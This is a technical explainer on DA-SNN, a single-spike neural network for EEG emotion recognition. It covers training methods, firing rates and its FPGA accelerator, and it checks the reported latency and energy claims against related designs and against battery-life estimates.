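Moving windows can also help when all the features are weaker than usual. With the earlier ten-step encoding rule, lowering every feature by 0.2 delays every spike by two steps. The gaps between spikes stay the same, so the neuron in the example would also fire two steps later. A window that moved with the spikes would capture the same pattern, whereas a fixed window might cut off its end.

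Closing a window early mostly removes weak features, because their spikes arrive last. Losing them usually does the least harm, but a late spike with a negative weight may be needed to stop a neuron from firing wrongly. Training the network with the same moving windows would let the weights adjust to the spikes that the windows leave out.

### Why spikes make training difficult

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a spiking neuron, this calculation includes a chain of three factors:

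$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial V}\cdot\frac{\partial V}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $V$ is the membrane potential, and $s$ is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it does not. The middle factor is zero whenever the potential is above or below the threshold. For example, if the potential is 0.6 and the threshold is 1, a slightly larger weight might raise the potential to 0.61, but the neuron still doesn't fire and the error stays the same. The whole product is then zero, so training leaves the weight unchanged. At the threshold itself, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

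#### Surrogate gradients

One remedy keeps the real spikes when the network runs but uses a smooth substitute for the missing derivative when the program adjusts the weights. A common choice is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial V} \approx \frac{1}{(1 + k\,|V - \theta|)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold and $k$ sets how quickly the value falls as the potential moves away from it. With $k = 5$ and a threshold of 1, the substitute derivative is 0.64 at a potential of 0.95, 0.11 at 0.6 and 0.03 at zero. Neurons that nearly fired therefore receive large adjustments, and neurons far from firing receive small ones. The method works with many kinds of spiking neuron and can adjust neurons that stayed silent, but the direction of each adjustment is only approximate. In a single-spike network, the designer also has to block any further spikes after the first.

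Surrogate gradients are usually used with backpropagation through time, in which the program runs the network forward and then works backwards through every step to find how each weight contributed to the error. To do this, it has to store each neuron's potential at every step. For a network of 1,000 neurons, that means 10,000 potentials per training example over ten steps, or a million over 1,000 steps.

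Jin and colleagues avoid this memory use and delay with a training method that only moves forward in time. Their FPGA trains and runs the network, and they report accuracy comparable to that of backpropagation through time. A wearable that trained itself this way could adapt to its owner without sending recordings elsewhere, though it would still need labelled examples.

#### Exact gradients of spike times

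The other standard remedy treats the time of a spike as the neuron's output. Firing is all-or-nothing, but the firing time usually changes smoothly as the weights change. In the neuron described above, setting $V(t)$ equal to the threshold and solving for the output time gives

$$t_{\text{out}} = \frac{\theta + \sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the sums include only inputs that arrived before the output spike. In the worked example, this is (1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) ÷ 0.5 = 4.8. The derivatives follow directly:

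$$\frac{\partial t_{\text{out}}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{t_i - t_{\text{out}}}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial t_{\text{out}}}{\partial t_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For the first input's weight, the derivative is (1 − 4.8) ÷ 0.5 = −7.6, so raising that weight by 0.01 makes the neuron fire about 0.076 steps earlier. For the second input's weight, it is −1.6. The first weight has a larger effect because the first input's current has been flowing for longer. The second formula lets the program carry the calculation back to earlier layers. For example, delaying the second input by one step delays the output by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 steps.

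To compare the output times with the correct label, a program can turn them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-t_c}}{\sum_j e^{-t_j}}$$

The output times of 7, 9 and 10 become probabilities of about 0.84 for "positive", 0.11 for "neutral" and 0.04 for "negative". If the correct label were "neutral", training would adjust the weights so that the "neutral" neuron fired earlier and the others later.

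Exact gradients don't need a substitute curve or a record of every time step, but they have two main weaknesses. A neuron that stays silent has no firing time, so the formulas can't be used to adjust its weights, and it may stay silent for every input. Designers often add a penalty that pushes such neurons back towards their thresholds. The formulas also divide by the sum of the weights. When that sum is close to zero, the potential climbs very slowly, and a tiny change in a weight can move the output spike by many steps.

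Neuroscience News doesn't say how the Beijing team trained the classifier, and both methods can produce a single-spike network. If the team used exact gradients, silent neurons would be a problem, since on average about 65% of DA-SNN's neurons don't fire during an inference. Those neurons would learn only if other inputs made them fire or the team added a penalty.

### What a 35% firing rate means

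Each neuron in DA-SNN fires at most once per inference, so the 35% firing rate is the share of neurons that fire. In networks whose neurons can fire repeatedly, the term usually describes how often each neuron fires. At DA-SNN's rate, a network of 1,000 neurons would produce about 350 spikes per classification. The 35% is an average, and the rate may differ greatly between layers and between inputs.

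*UDC-SNN* reports an EEG spiking rate of about 0.47, measured with one sample for each emotional scale. If that rate is an average per time step, as is usual, and the network runs for four steps, each neuron fires about 1.9 times per inference on average, more than five times as often as in DA-SNN.

Only 35% of neurons fire, but computation falls by half rather than by 65%. The difference may come from the work of updating each neuron's potential and comparing it with the threshold at every step. In the earlier example of 50 neurons with 100 inputs, 35 input spikes require 1,750 additions, while an ordinary layer needs 5,000 operations if each multiplication and the addition after it count as one. That is a 65% reduction, but it leaves out the spiking layer's updates and comparisons.

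| | Ordinary layer | Spiking layer, ten steps | Spiking layer, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for incoming values or spikes | 5,000 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Updates of potentials | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Comparisons with the threshold | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,750 | 2,250 |
| Share of the ordinary layer's total | 100% | 55% | 45% |

These totals are near one half and show how a shorter window can reduce the work even when the number of spikes stays the same. How the neurons are connected could also explain the difference. Each spike requires one addition for every neuron that receives it, so the network needs more additions if its best-connected neurons fire more often than average.

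The halving of operations is theoretical, calculated relative to a dense network that doesn't skip zeros. Ordinary networks can also produce many zeros, so hardware that skips them could achieve part of the same saving without spikes.

### How earlier spiking networks differ

DA-SNN's single spikes and moving windows change when its neurons compute. Three earlier spiking networks for EEG emotion recognition instead made their main changes in how they prepare the EEG or combine information from different electrodes.

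| Network | Input to the spiking layers | Main feature of the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| EESCN | Two-dimensional frames | Spiking layers that extract features across space and time |
| SGLNet | EEG from several electrodes | Learned connections between electrodes, plus long-term memory units |
| ELAI-SGCN | Spikes from a trainable encoder that reads raw EEG | Learned connections between electrodes, computed with spikes |
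| DA-SNN | Single spikes from gated entropy values on a grid | Integration windows that move with the spikes |

*EESCN* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the most similar to DA-SNN in how it arranges its input. One module converts EEG into two-dimensional frames, and a spiking framework extracts features from them for classification. Like the Beijing team's grid, the frames let a network treat EEG somewhat like a series of images. Xu, Pan and colleagues report that EESCN runs faster and uses less memory than existing spiking methods.

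SGLNet combines two additions to a spiking network. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A spiking neural network with adaptive graph convolution and LSTM*, use a graph, a set of points with connections between them, in which the points represent electrodes. A graph convolution updates each electrode's value by combining the values of the electrodes connected to it. In a simple form,

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$$

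where $x_j$ is the value at electrode $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to electrode $i$. "Adaptive" means that the network learns these strengths. The electrodes F7 and F8, which sit at opposite edges of a flat grid, can therefore have a strong direct connection if their signals are useful together.

SGLNet also adds long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have learned gates that control what they store, keep and pass on. With a leak factor of 0.9, a leaky spiking neuron retains 35% of an input after ten steps and only 0.5% after 50. An LSTM unit can keep information for much longer, which suits emotions that last for many seconds, but its gates add computation at every step.

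ELAI-SGCN also learns the connections between electrodes. Liu and colleagues describe a trainable encoder that turns raw EEG directly into spikes. Training can therefore find useful patterns in the waveform, whereas DA-SNN's entropy calculation discards the waveform before the gate and spiking layers. The graph convolution then uses spikes to model how brain regions interact. When $x_j$ can only be 0 or 1, the circuit can compute the formula above without multiplication by adding the connection strengths of the electrodes that spiked.

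The resulting network is small, even though it learns connections between electrodes. On DEAP, ELAI-SGCN has 60,480 adjustable numbers and needs about 360,000 arithmetic operations. At one byte each, those numbers would fit in about 60 kilobytes of memory. Liu and colleagues report that, on SEED, it has 99.8% fewer adjustable numbers than Dynamic Graph Convolutional Neural Networks, a non-spiking method that also learns these connections, and needs less than 1/250 of the arithmetic.

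However, a learned set of connections depends on the headset. A full table has 1,024 entries for DEAP's 32 electrodes and 196 for DREAMER's 14, so a designer who changed headsets would have to train a new table or select and adapt part of the old one. A small convolutional filter can slide over a grid from either headset without changing size.

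## What is the hardware, and is it a chip?

The accelerator that runs DA-SNN is a custom circuit design loaded onto a Xilinx Zynq-7020, a general-purpose FPGA chip that anyone can buy. Xilinx designed the chip for customers in many industries, not specifically for EEG or spiking networks. Neuroscience News names this FPGA but also describes a neuromorphic chip and a custom silicon accelerator. The team measured the accelerator's speed and energy use on the FPGA, which ran at 100 MHz.

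### What the Zynq-7020 contains

The Zynq-7020 combines two ordinary Arm processor cores with programmable logic on one chip. AMD, which bought Xilinx in 2022, lists a top speed of 866 MHz for the cores on its product page, *Zynq 7000*. Engineers build their own circuits in the programmable logic, and Xilinx's *Zynq-7000 SoC Data Sheet* (2018) lists how much of it the chip has.

| Component | Amount | What it does |
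|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 53,200 | Each stores the output of a small logic function for every possible input |
| Flip-flops | 106,400 | Each holds one bit from one clock tick to the next |
| Block memory | 4.9 megabits | Stores weights, potentials and other data |
| Multiply-and-add units | 220 | Each multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total |

A look-up table with six inputs holds 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs. An engineer can make the table behave like any six-input logic circuit by choosing those bits. Programmable switches connect the tables to one another. Loading a new configuration file changes both the tables and the connections, so the same chip becomes a different circuit.

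The accelerator may use only a fraction of this capacity, which is ample for a compact EEG network. The block memory holds about 630 kilobytes, ten times the 60 kilobytes that ELAI-SGCN's weights would need. At 100 MHz, 18 microseconds is 1,800 clock ticks. In that time, the 220 multiply-and-add units could perform at most 396,000 operations, and ELAI-SGCN needs about 360,000 on DEAP. Keeping nearly every unit busy at every tick is unrealistic, but a small network can run on this chip in tens of microseconds even without the savings from spikes.

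The processor cores usually do some of the work too. *Hardware-Software Co-optimised Fast and Accurate Deep Reconfigurable Spiking Inference Accelerator Architecture Design* (2024) describes a spiking accelerator on a PYNQ-Z2, a development board with a Zynq-7020. Its processor prepares the input, and a separate memory chip stores the input and the network's weights. The programmable logic then runs the network layer by layer, loading the spikes and weights for each layer and calculating the result. If the Beijing system divides the work similarly, measuring only the programmable logic would miss the energy used by the processor and external memory.

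### How an FPGA differs from a custom chip

A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), contains only the transistors and wires that one design needs. In an FPGA, signals pass through look-up tables and programmable switches, which take up space, add delay and use energy. On chips made with the same 90-nanometre process, FPGA circuits built only from look-up tables and flip-flops took up about 35 times as much area as equivalent custom circuits, ran three to four times slower, and used about 14 times as much power for switching. Ready-made multipliers and memory blocks cut the area gap to about 18 times and generally narrow the power gap too. AMD's *Zynq 7000 Product Brief* lists a newer 28-nanometre process for the Zynq-7020's family, so the ratios may differ for that chip.

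| | FPGA | Custom chip | What this means for DA-SNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Higher | Lower | A custom version would probably use less than 2.66 microjoules per classification |
| Speed | Slower | Faster | A custom version might take around 5 microseconds, but a wearer would not notice the difference |
| Cost | No manufacturing costs for the designer, but a higher price per chip | A large cost before the first chip, then a low price per chip | An FPGA suits a prototype, and a custom chip suits a mass-market wearable |
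| Flexibility | Engineers can reload the whole circuit | The circuit is fixed, though weights can stay adjustable | The team can still change the layers or the number of electrodes |

A custom version would probably use more than 0.19 microjoules, the result of dividing 2.66 microjoules by 14. The factor of 14 covers only switching, and the gap is smaller for ready-made blocks, which may already handle much of the accelerator's arithmetic and memory.

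*A Survey of Spiking Neural Network Accelerator on FPGA* (Isik, 2023) gives flexibility as a main reason for choosing FPGAs, since new kinds of network layer appear faster than companies can design, verify and manufacture large custom chips. *Spiking Neural Networks in Imaging*, a review, calls reconfigurable hardware a middle ground and custom chips the most efficient option, because with a custom chip engineers can design the sensor and processor together. A custom EEG chip could likewise combine the classifier with the amplifiers and converters that read the electrodes.

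*A compressed sensing neuromorphic processor for sparse signal classification* estimates how a small spiking processor would perform as a custom chip before anyone manufactures it. Its designers first tested the circuit on a larger Zynq chip, where it used 547 look-up tables, about 1% of the number in a Zynq-7020. A PC sent it the pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, and it gave its answer after pixel 770, the last one it needed. The designers then ran a custom-chip version through commercial design and analysis software. Such an estimate is more reliable than dividing by an average ratio because it accounts for the actual circuit, but it remains a prediction until someone measures a finished chip.

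### Two clocks and a handshake

Most digital circuits follow a single clock, a signal that switches on and off at a fixed rate. At 100 MHz it ticks every 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and at each tick the flip-flops store the values at their inputs. The clock signal has to reach every part of the circuit at almost the same moment, and the wires that carry it use energy at every tick.

The Beijing accelerator uses a globally asynchronous, locally synchronous (GALS) design, in which separate blocks have their own clocks. Neuroscience News reports that it has two blocks. One performs tensor arithmetic (calculations on grids of numbers) and generates the spikes, and the other runs the spiking layers. The review of imaging networks describes a similar combination in an FPGA system by Lemaire and colleagues, which classifies satellite images with ordinary convolutions and spiking layers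 in one pipeline.

Separate clocks let each block run at the speed that suits it and pause while the other works. The first block could also prepare the next window of EEG while the second classifies the current one.

Passing data between them is difficult because two clocks that both nominally run at 100 MHz never match exactly. If they differ by 50 parts per million, one gains a full tick on the other every 20,000 ticks, or 0.2 milliseconds. The receiving block therefore cannot use its own clock to determine when new data is ready. If a flip-flop reads a wire just as the signal is changing, its output can briefly hover between 0 and 1, and some parts of the circuit may read it as 0 while others read it as 1.

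The accelerator solves this with a handshake of requests and acknowledgements. Suppose feature 12 has a value of 0.9, so it produces a spike at step 1. In a common type of handshake, the spike would cross in six stages:

1. The first block puts a label, "feature 12, step 1", on a set of data wires and holds it there.
2. It switches a request wire from 0 to 1.
3. In the spiking block, the request passes through two flip-flops in a row. If the first one hovers, it has a full tick to settle before the second one reads it.
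4. The spiking block copies the label, which is steady by now, and switches an acknowledgement wire from 0 to 1.
5. The acknowledgement passes through two flip-flops in the first block, which then switches the request back to 0 and can change the data wires.
6. When that change reaches the spiking block, it switches the acknowledgement back to 0, and the wires are ready for the next spike.

If the spiking block is busy, it delays the acknowledgement and the first block waits, so no spike is lost. But each transfer takes about ten ticks, because four signal changes must cross between the clocks. DEAP's 32 electrodes and four frequency bands would give 128 features per window. If 45 of them fired, sending their spikes one at a time would take about 450 ticks, a quarter of the 1,800 available. A designer could instead send all the spikes for one time step together, as a row of 128 ones and zeros.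 Ten time steps would then need ten transfers, or about 100 ticks.

The handshake must also preserve each spike's time step, which represents the feature's value. The label can include the step number, or the spiking block can wait to advance its step counter until the first block signals that it has sent every spike for the current step. Either way, a slow transfer delays the classification without changing it.

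*Asynchronous Network-on-Chip Architecture for Neuromorphic Processor* suggests how much energy the GALS approach can save. It describes a larger GALS system called NosralC, a network that connects the cores of a neuromorphic processor. The network's routers are clocked, but the links between them are not. On four neuromorphic datasets, NosralC used 37.5% to 38.9% less power than a fully clocked version, and its average delay was 5.5% to 8.0% shorter. It needed up to 6% more circuitry and had 0.8% to 2.4% lower throughput.

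The Beijing accelerator may save less because it has only two clock domains. FPGAs also have dedicated wiring for distributing a clock, so the team avoided some of the difficulty of building a clock network, one of the problems NosralC addresses. The GALS design may therefore bring more benefit on a custom chip than on the Zynq-7020.

Researchers at the same institute and at Lanzhou University have also designed a custom chip. In *Acquisition Technology of Multimodality Neurophysiological Signals Based on Asynchronous Chip*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues call it the first asynchronous chip for processing physiological signals. They argue that synchronous equipment cannot record nervous-system activity precisely and efficiently because that activity does not follow a regular clock. The DA-SNN results came from a separate device, an FPGA.

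### Processing elements that wait for spikes

Within the spiking block, small circuits called processing elements update the neurons. Neuroscience News reports that each element activates only when a spike arrives. When the spike from feature 12 arrives, the circuit uses its label to find the weights to fetch. If the feature connects to 50 neurons, the elements for those neurons add 50 weights, one to each neuron's potential, and check whether any potential has reached its threshold. The other elements stay idle and keep their stored values.

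This saves switching energy. Changing a wire from 0 to 1 means charging it, much like a tiny battery, and changing it back releases the charge. The average power this takes is

$$P_{\text{switch}} = \alpha\, C\, V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the circuit's total capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), $V$ is the supply voltage, $f$ is the clock frequency, and $\alpha$ is the share of that capacitance that the circuit charges in an average tick. Idle elements lower $\alpha$.

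They do not stop leakage, the small current that flows through transistors even when nothing is switching. The clock also uses energy unless the design stops it. Suppose an accelerator uses 60 milliwatts for switching when its elements are constantly active, plus 20 for the clock and 40 for leakage. If the elements were active only 35% of the time, switching would use 21 milliwatts, but total power would fall only from 120 milliwatts to 81, or by about a third.

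Idle power matters even more in a wearable. A device that classified emotion once a second would compute for 18 microseconds and be idle the other 99.998% of the time. If the chip drew 1 milliwatt while idle, it would use about 1,000 microjoules per second, more than 370 times the energy of the classification. Switching the power off between classifications would avoid this, but a Zynq-7020 loses its configuration without power and has to reload it. A custom chip keeps its circuit design permanently and can cut the power to individual idle blocks.

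Activating elements only when spikes arrive also limits the choice of neuron. In the steady-current neuron from the earlier example, the first input alone would bring the potential to the threshold at step 6, when no new spike arrives to activate the element. The circuit could calculate the firing time in advance and set a timer, but this requires a division. It could also check every neuron at every step, as the clock-driven accelerator by Wu and colleagues does, but that loses much of the saving.

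A third option is a neuron whose potential changes only when a spike arrives, with earlier spikes having a larger effect. With ten time steps, for example, a spike at step $t$ could add $w(10 - t)$ to the potential, so a weight of 0.1 would add 0.9 at step 1 but 0.2 at step 8. This option best matches the description in Neuroscience News, although the team may have found another solution.

### Other spiking accelerators on FPGAs

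Running spiking networks on FPGAs is well established, and 100 MHz is an ordinary clock speed for such designs. The processor in *Characterization of a Spiking Convolutional Processor for FPGA* runs at the same speed on a Zynq-7100, which has about five times as many logic cells as the Zynq-7020. Like the Beijing accelerator, that processor is event-driven, but its events come directly from a sensor or a sensor recording, with no feature calculation first.

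A circuit's maximum clock speed depends on how much work it does in one tick. Ansari and Wielgosz (2026), in *A Time-Multiplexed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator with Pipelined Readout for FPGA Inference*, raised the maximum for a digit classifier from 13.3 to 167 MHz by pipelining it, which means dividing a long calculation into shorter stages separated by flip-flops. Their circuit receives its 784 inputs one bit at a time. At one input per tick, a full pass would take about 59 microseconds at 13.3 MHz and 4.7 microseconds at 167 MHz. The time grows with the number of inputs, and they caution that the approach suits only networks of limited size.

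Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Isik notes that weights fill much of an FPGA's on-chip memory, which is why many designs use shorter numbers, sometimes only one bit per weight. Ali, Navardi and Mohsenin (2024), in *Energy-Aware FPGA Implementation of Spiking Neural Network with LIF Neurons*, built a network that warns small vehicles of collisions. They report that it was 86% more energy-efficient than a convolutional network with binary weights. But it connects 4,096 image pixels to 512 neurons, which requires about 2.1 million weights. At 16 bits each, these weights would need more than six times the block memory of a Zynq-7020.

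DA-SNN's entropy features help avoid this problem. A one-second window from 32 electrodes, at 128 readings a second, also contains 4,096 numbers. Reducing it to 128 entropy values would make a fully connected first layer 32 times smaller, with about 65,500 weights for 512 neurons. At 16 bits each, these would fit in about a fifth of the Zynq-7020's block memory. However, calculating the entropy takes extra circuitry or processor time.

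Shorter numbers save logic as well as memory. *System-level FPGA validation of a trainable and robust multiplier-free spiking neural network* compares two versions of a digit classifier that differ only in precision. Going from 32 to 16 bits cut the look-up tables from 24,907 to 12,306 and accuracy from 82.9% to 81.6%. Following the neuron's equation more closely over time does not always improve accuracy either. The same paper lists two earlier designs that both scored 86.5%, although the more exact one used 88,053 look-up tables, too many for a Zynq-7020, and the simpler one used 45,531.

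Training usually needs more precision than inference because each adjustment to a weight can be very small. A 16-bit weight with a smallest step of about 0.001, for instance, could not record an adjustment of 0.0001. Jin and colleagues built an FPGA that trains its own network, so it mixes precisions to keep training stable without making every number long. A wearable that only ran an already trained emotion classifier could use short numbers throughout, but one that adapted to its owner would need some of that extra precision.

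## What do 18 microseconds and one-fortieth of the energy measure?

The accelerator takes 18 microseconds and 2.66 microjoules to classify one window of EEG. A wearer would wait far longer for a result because the device must first record the window. Most of a wearable's energy also goes to other components. The fortyfold energy saving is relative to EEGNet, which differs from DA-SNN in many ways besides its lack of spikes.

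Dividing the energy by the time gives the accelerator's average power while it computes:

$$\frac{2.66\ \text{microjoules}}{18\ \text{microseconds}} \approx 0.148\ \text{watts} = 148\ \text{milliwatts}$$

If the accelerator made one classification a second and used no power in between, its average would fall to 2.66 microwatts.

EEGNet used about forty times as much energy, roughly 106 microjoules, and took milliseconds. Its average power was 106 milliwatts if it took one millisecond, or 21 milliwatts if it took five. If it took more than 0.72 milliseconds, it drew less power on average than DA-SNN and used more energy only because it ran longer.

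### When the timer starts

An inference time usually covers only the time the network takes to process prepared data, but engineers can start the timer at several points. *Keeping Inference in the Radio* (Sánchez, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking accelerator that recognises walking, running and other movements from the way a person's body reflects a wireless signal. The radio produces a column of data every 8.64 milliseconds, and the network gives one label for every 200 columns. The accelerator's measured delay varies greatly depending on what the timer covers.

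| What the timer covers | Time |
|---|---|
| Work left after the last column arrives | 2 microseconds |
| Processing a whole stored window inside the circuit | 206 microseconds |
| The same, plus data transfer and software | 431 microseconds |
| Recording the window | 1.73 seconds |

DA-SNN's 18 microseconds could include the entropy calculation, but only if the team built a lot of parallel circuitry for it. For a one-second window of 128 readings, the fast Fourier transform takes 448 basic steps per electrode, or 14,336 steps for 32 electrodes. A circuit that performed one step per clock tick would need 143 microseconds, eight times the reported total. Sixteen such circuits would finish in 9 microseconds and use about 64 of the Zynq-7020's 220 multiply-and-add units. That is possible, but it would be simpler to calculate the features on the chip's processor cores and time only the accelerator.

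The difference hardly matters to the wearer, because recording the window takes far longer than classifying it. With a one-second window, DA-SNN would deliver its label 1.000018 seconds after recording began, and a network that took five milliseconds would deliver it after 1.005 seconds. *UDC-SNN* reports about 2 milliseconds of computation on a graphics processor for each 1,000-millisecond window. *BioCNN* (2020), an earlier hardware design that detects emotion from EEG with a conventional network, gives 150 milliseconds as the time required for human interaction. EEGNet takes only a few milliseconds, which is already well below that.

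A change of emotion takes longer still to show up. Suppose the windows last one second and don't overlap, and the classifier recognises a new emotion once that emotion fills at least half of a window. If the change comes halfway through a window, the correct label appears half a second later. If the change comes just after halfway, the label appears almost 1.5 seconds later, at the end of the next window. With three-second windows, the delay would be between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds. Overlapping the windows would shorten the longest delays, whereas a faster circuit would make almost no difference.

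### Whether the energy includes idle power

An energy figure for an FPGA depends on whether engineers subtract the chip's idle power. A typical power monitor is too slow to measure a single inference, so Sánchez and colleagues replayed a stored window continuously, took 1,000 power readings and multiplied the average increase over idle by the time one inference takes.

The supply for the programmable logic drew 33 to 50 milliwatts with one of the spiking designs loaded but idle. Running the medium-sized spiking network added only 1.8 milliwatts. Each inference therefore used 0.38 microjoules excluding idle power, or about 7 to 11 microjoules including it.

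Whether idle power is counted could also change the fortyfold ratio. Suppose EEGNet took 2 milliseconds on an FPGA that drew 33 milliwatts when idle. Idle power would account for 66 of EEGNet's 106 microjoules but only 0.6 of DA-SNN's 2.66. Subtracting it from both would reduce the ratio from 40 to about 20. If EEGNet took 5 milliseconds, idle power alone would use 165 microjoules, more than the reported total, so the team must have excluded it or used a chip that draws less when idle. Sánchez and colleagues used a much larger FPGA than the Zynq-7020, so 33 milliwatts is only a guide.

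### What drains a wearable's battery

A small 3.7-volt battery with a capacity of 100 milliamp-hours stores about 1,330 joules. At one classification a second, that would power DA-SNN's inferences for about 16 years, or EEGNet's for about 145 days. In practice, the battery would lose its charge through ageing and leakage long before 16 years.

The rest of the system uses much more energy than the classifier. Tianjin University's three-gram device records and transmits EEG without classifying emotion, and it runs for 8 to 10 hours. If its battery held 100 milliamp-hours, which is generous for such a light device, its average power would be around 41 milliwatts. Running EEGNet once a second would then shorten a nine-hour charge by about a minute and a half, while running DA-SNN instead would shorten it by two seconds.

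Recording can take less power than that. *Neural chip decodes interactions between brain regions* (Luterbacher, 2026) describes LogSync, an implantable chip from the Swiss university EPFL. LogSync records signals inside the brain, extracts features and classifies mental states on less than 200 microwatts. The table shows how long the same 1,330 joules would power different loads.

| Load | Average power | Battery life |
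|---|---|---|
| DA-SNN, one inference a second, no idle power | 2.66 microwatts | 16 years |
| EEGNet, one inference a second, no idle power | 106 microwatts | 145 days |
| The whole LogSync chip | Under 200 microwatts | At least 77 days |
| Idle programmable logic in the FPGA that Sánchez and colleagues used | 33 to 60 milliwatts | 6 to 11 hours |
| DA-SNN's accelerator, computing without a break | 148 milliwatts | 2.5 hours |

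These figures don't support Neuroscience News's general claim that conventional networks drain portable batteries within hours. Even if a device ran EEGNet at every sampling point, 128 times a second, the battery would last 27 hours. It would last three and a half hours at 1,000 readings a second, which is far more often than anyone needs an emotion label.

The claim can be true of much larger networks. *UDC-SNN* estimates at least 35,190 microjoules per classification for VGG-16, an image-recognition network that Siddharth and colleagues applied to pictures made from brain and heart signals. At one classification a second, VGG-16 would empty the battery in about ten and a half hours. So a designer could get most of the benefit by replacing a large network with a compact one such as EEGNet. An FPGA prototype would also empty the battery within hours, whichever network it ran, if it idled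 at the power levels in the table.

### Where the fortyfold saving comes from

DA-SNN needs half the operations of a dense network but uses one-fortieth of EEGNet's energy. The two ratios can differ this much because EEGNet differs from DA-SNN in more than its lack of spikes.

The networks receive very different inputs. EEGNet normally takes the voltages themselves as input. In the standard version for EEG sampled 128 times a second, the first layer slides eight filters, each 64 samples long, along the signal from every electrode. This takes about 2.1 million multiplications for one second of EEG from 32 electrodes. The ordinary layer in the earlier example, which connects 128 entropy values to 512 neurons, needs about 65,500, or one thirty-second as many.

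Calculating the entropy also uses energy, but not enough to cancel this advantage. The Fourier transforms for 32 electrodes take at most about 57,300 multiplications. Adding them to the layer's 65,500 gives about 123,000, one-seventeenth of the number in EEGNet's first layer. Precomputed features could therefore explain much of the energy saving even if the network had no spikes.

Spikes also replace multiplications with additions. *UDC-SNN* uses a standard estimate of 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit multiplication followed by an addition, and 0.9 picojoules for an addition alone. Halving the number of operations and cutting the energy of each by a factor of 5.1 would reduce total energy about tenfold. But this assumes the conventional network uses 32-bit numbers. Engineers often quantise a trained network, storing its numbers in fewer bits, commonly eight. Multiplying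 eight-bit whole numbers takes far less energy than multiplying 32-bit floating-point numbers, so quantising EEGNet would remove part of DA-SNN's advantage.

Microjoule figures from different papers may not be comparable. *UDC-SNN* reports 4.62 microjoules, an estimate that multiplies the number of operations by 0.9 picojoules and leaves out memory, clocks and idle power. DA-SNN's 2.66 microjoules come from a working FPGA, so the two figures can't show which network is more efficient.

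Hardware can make a large difference even when the network stays the same. In a 2026 FPGA study, Jin and colleagues compared three machines training the same spiking model.

| Machine | Samples per second | Energy per sample | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | About 50,000 | 0.5 millijoules | 25 watts |
| Graphics processor | About 20,000 | 5 millijoules | 100 watts |
| Ordinary processor | About 8,000 | 8.125 millijoules | 65 watts |

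All three machines ran a spiking network, so the use of spikes cannot explain these differences. The implied 65 watts is exactly the ordinary processor's rated power, so that result may be based on the rating rather than a measurement.

General-purpose hardware can also make a small network look slow. On a graphics processor, the *UDC-SNN* networks for heart and brain signals both took about 2 milliseconds, even though the brain network needs more than ten times as many operations. The paper attributes most of the delay to starting programs, scheduling work and accessing memory. Neuroscience News reports that DA-SNN and EEGNet were compared on an FPGA platform, which suggests that both networks avoided these delays. Even on the same FPGA, a custom circuit for DA-SNN could outperform a less carefully optimised EEGNet for reasons unrelated to spikes.

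### What a fair baseline would look like

A fairer test would replace DA-SNN's spiking layers with a small conventional network and keep everything else the same. The conventional network would receive the same gated entropy values, use eight-bit numbers and run on the same Zynq-7020 at 100 MHz. The team would tune both circuits with equal care and report each one's accuracy, time, energy above idle and total energy, including the energy used to calculate the features.

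Sánchez and colleagues ran a similar test for movement recognition, training on five people and testing on two others. They compared a spiking network with 128 hidden neurons and four output neurons to two conventional networks of the same shape on the same FPGA. One conventional network received the same on-or-off inputs as the spiking network, and the other received the original 16-bit values. Both used eight-bit weights.

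| Network | Accuracy | Time | Energy above idle | Energy including idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, on-or-off inputs | 94.7% | 206 microseconds | 0.38 microjoules | About 7 to 11 microjoules |
| Conventional, on-or-off inputs | 93.6% | 90 microseconds | 1.29 microjoules | About 6 to 7 microjoules |
| Conventional, 16-bit inputs | 95.9% | 105 microseconds | 2.88 microjoules | About 9 microjoules |

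The last column adds the measured range of idle power for each type of design. Excluding idle power, the spiking network used 3.4 to 7.6 times less energy than the conventional ones. This advantage largely disappears when idle power is included, because the spiking network takes about twice as long. The differences in accuracy are small enough to come from chance variation in training.

Even the 3.4-fold saving is only partly due to spikes. The software that generated the conventional circuits built them with about 200 parallel multipliers, while the spiking circuit had no multipliers and processed its inputs one after another. The conventional network with on-or-off inputs kept all its multipliers, although a circuit designed for such inputs would not need them. Sánchez and colleagues attribute the saving to simpler arithmetic, serial processing and a smaller circuit. Skipping inactive inputs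 contributed little, since power changed by less than half a milliwatt with the amount of activity.

If spikes reduced DA-SNN's energy use by a similar factor of 3.4 to 7.6, other differences from EEGNet would have to account for the remaining factor of 5 to 12, and smaller inputs and lower precision could easily do so.

### When spikes save energy

Researchers have also used energy models to work out when a spiking network beats a quantised one. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, paired networks that can represent the same number of values. A rate-coded neuron with five time steps can fire between zero and five times, giving six possible values, so they paired it with an ordinary neuron whose output has three bits. For a large layer, the spiking version saves energy on arithmetic if roughly

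$$T s < k(1 - \gamma)$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps, $s$ is the average share of neurons that fire at each step, $k$ is the energy of a multiplication and addition relative to an addition alone, and $\gamma$ is the share of zeros that the conventional network skips.

The left side is the average number of spikes per neuron, which is 0.35 for DA-SNN because its firing rate is 35%. With $k = 5.1$ and a conventional network that skips 80% of its values, the right side is 1.02. DA-SNN would therefore use much less energy on arithmetic.

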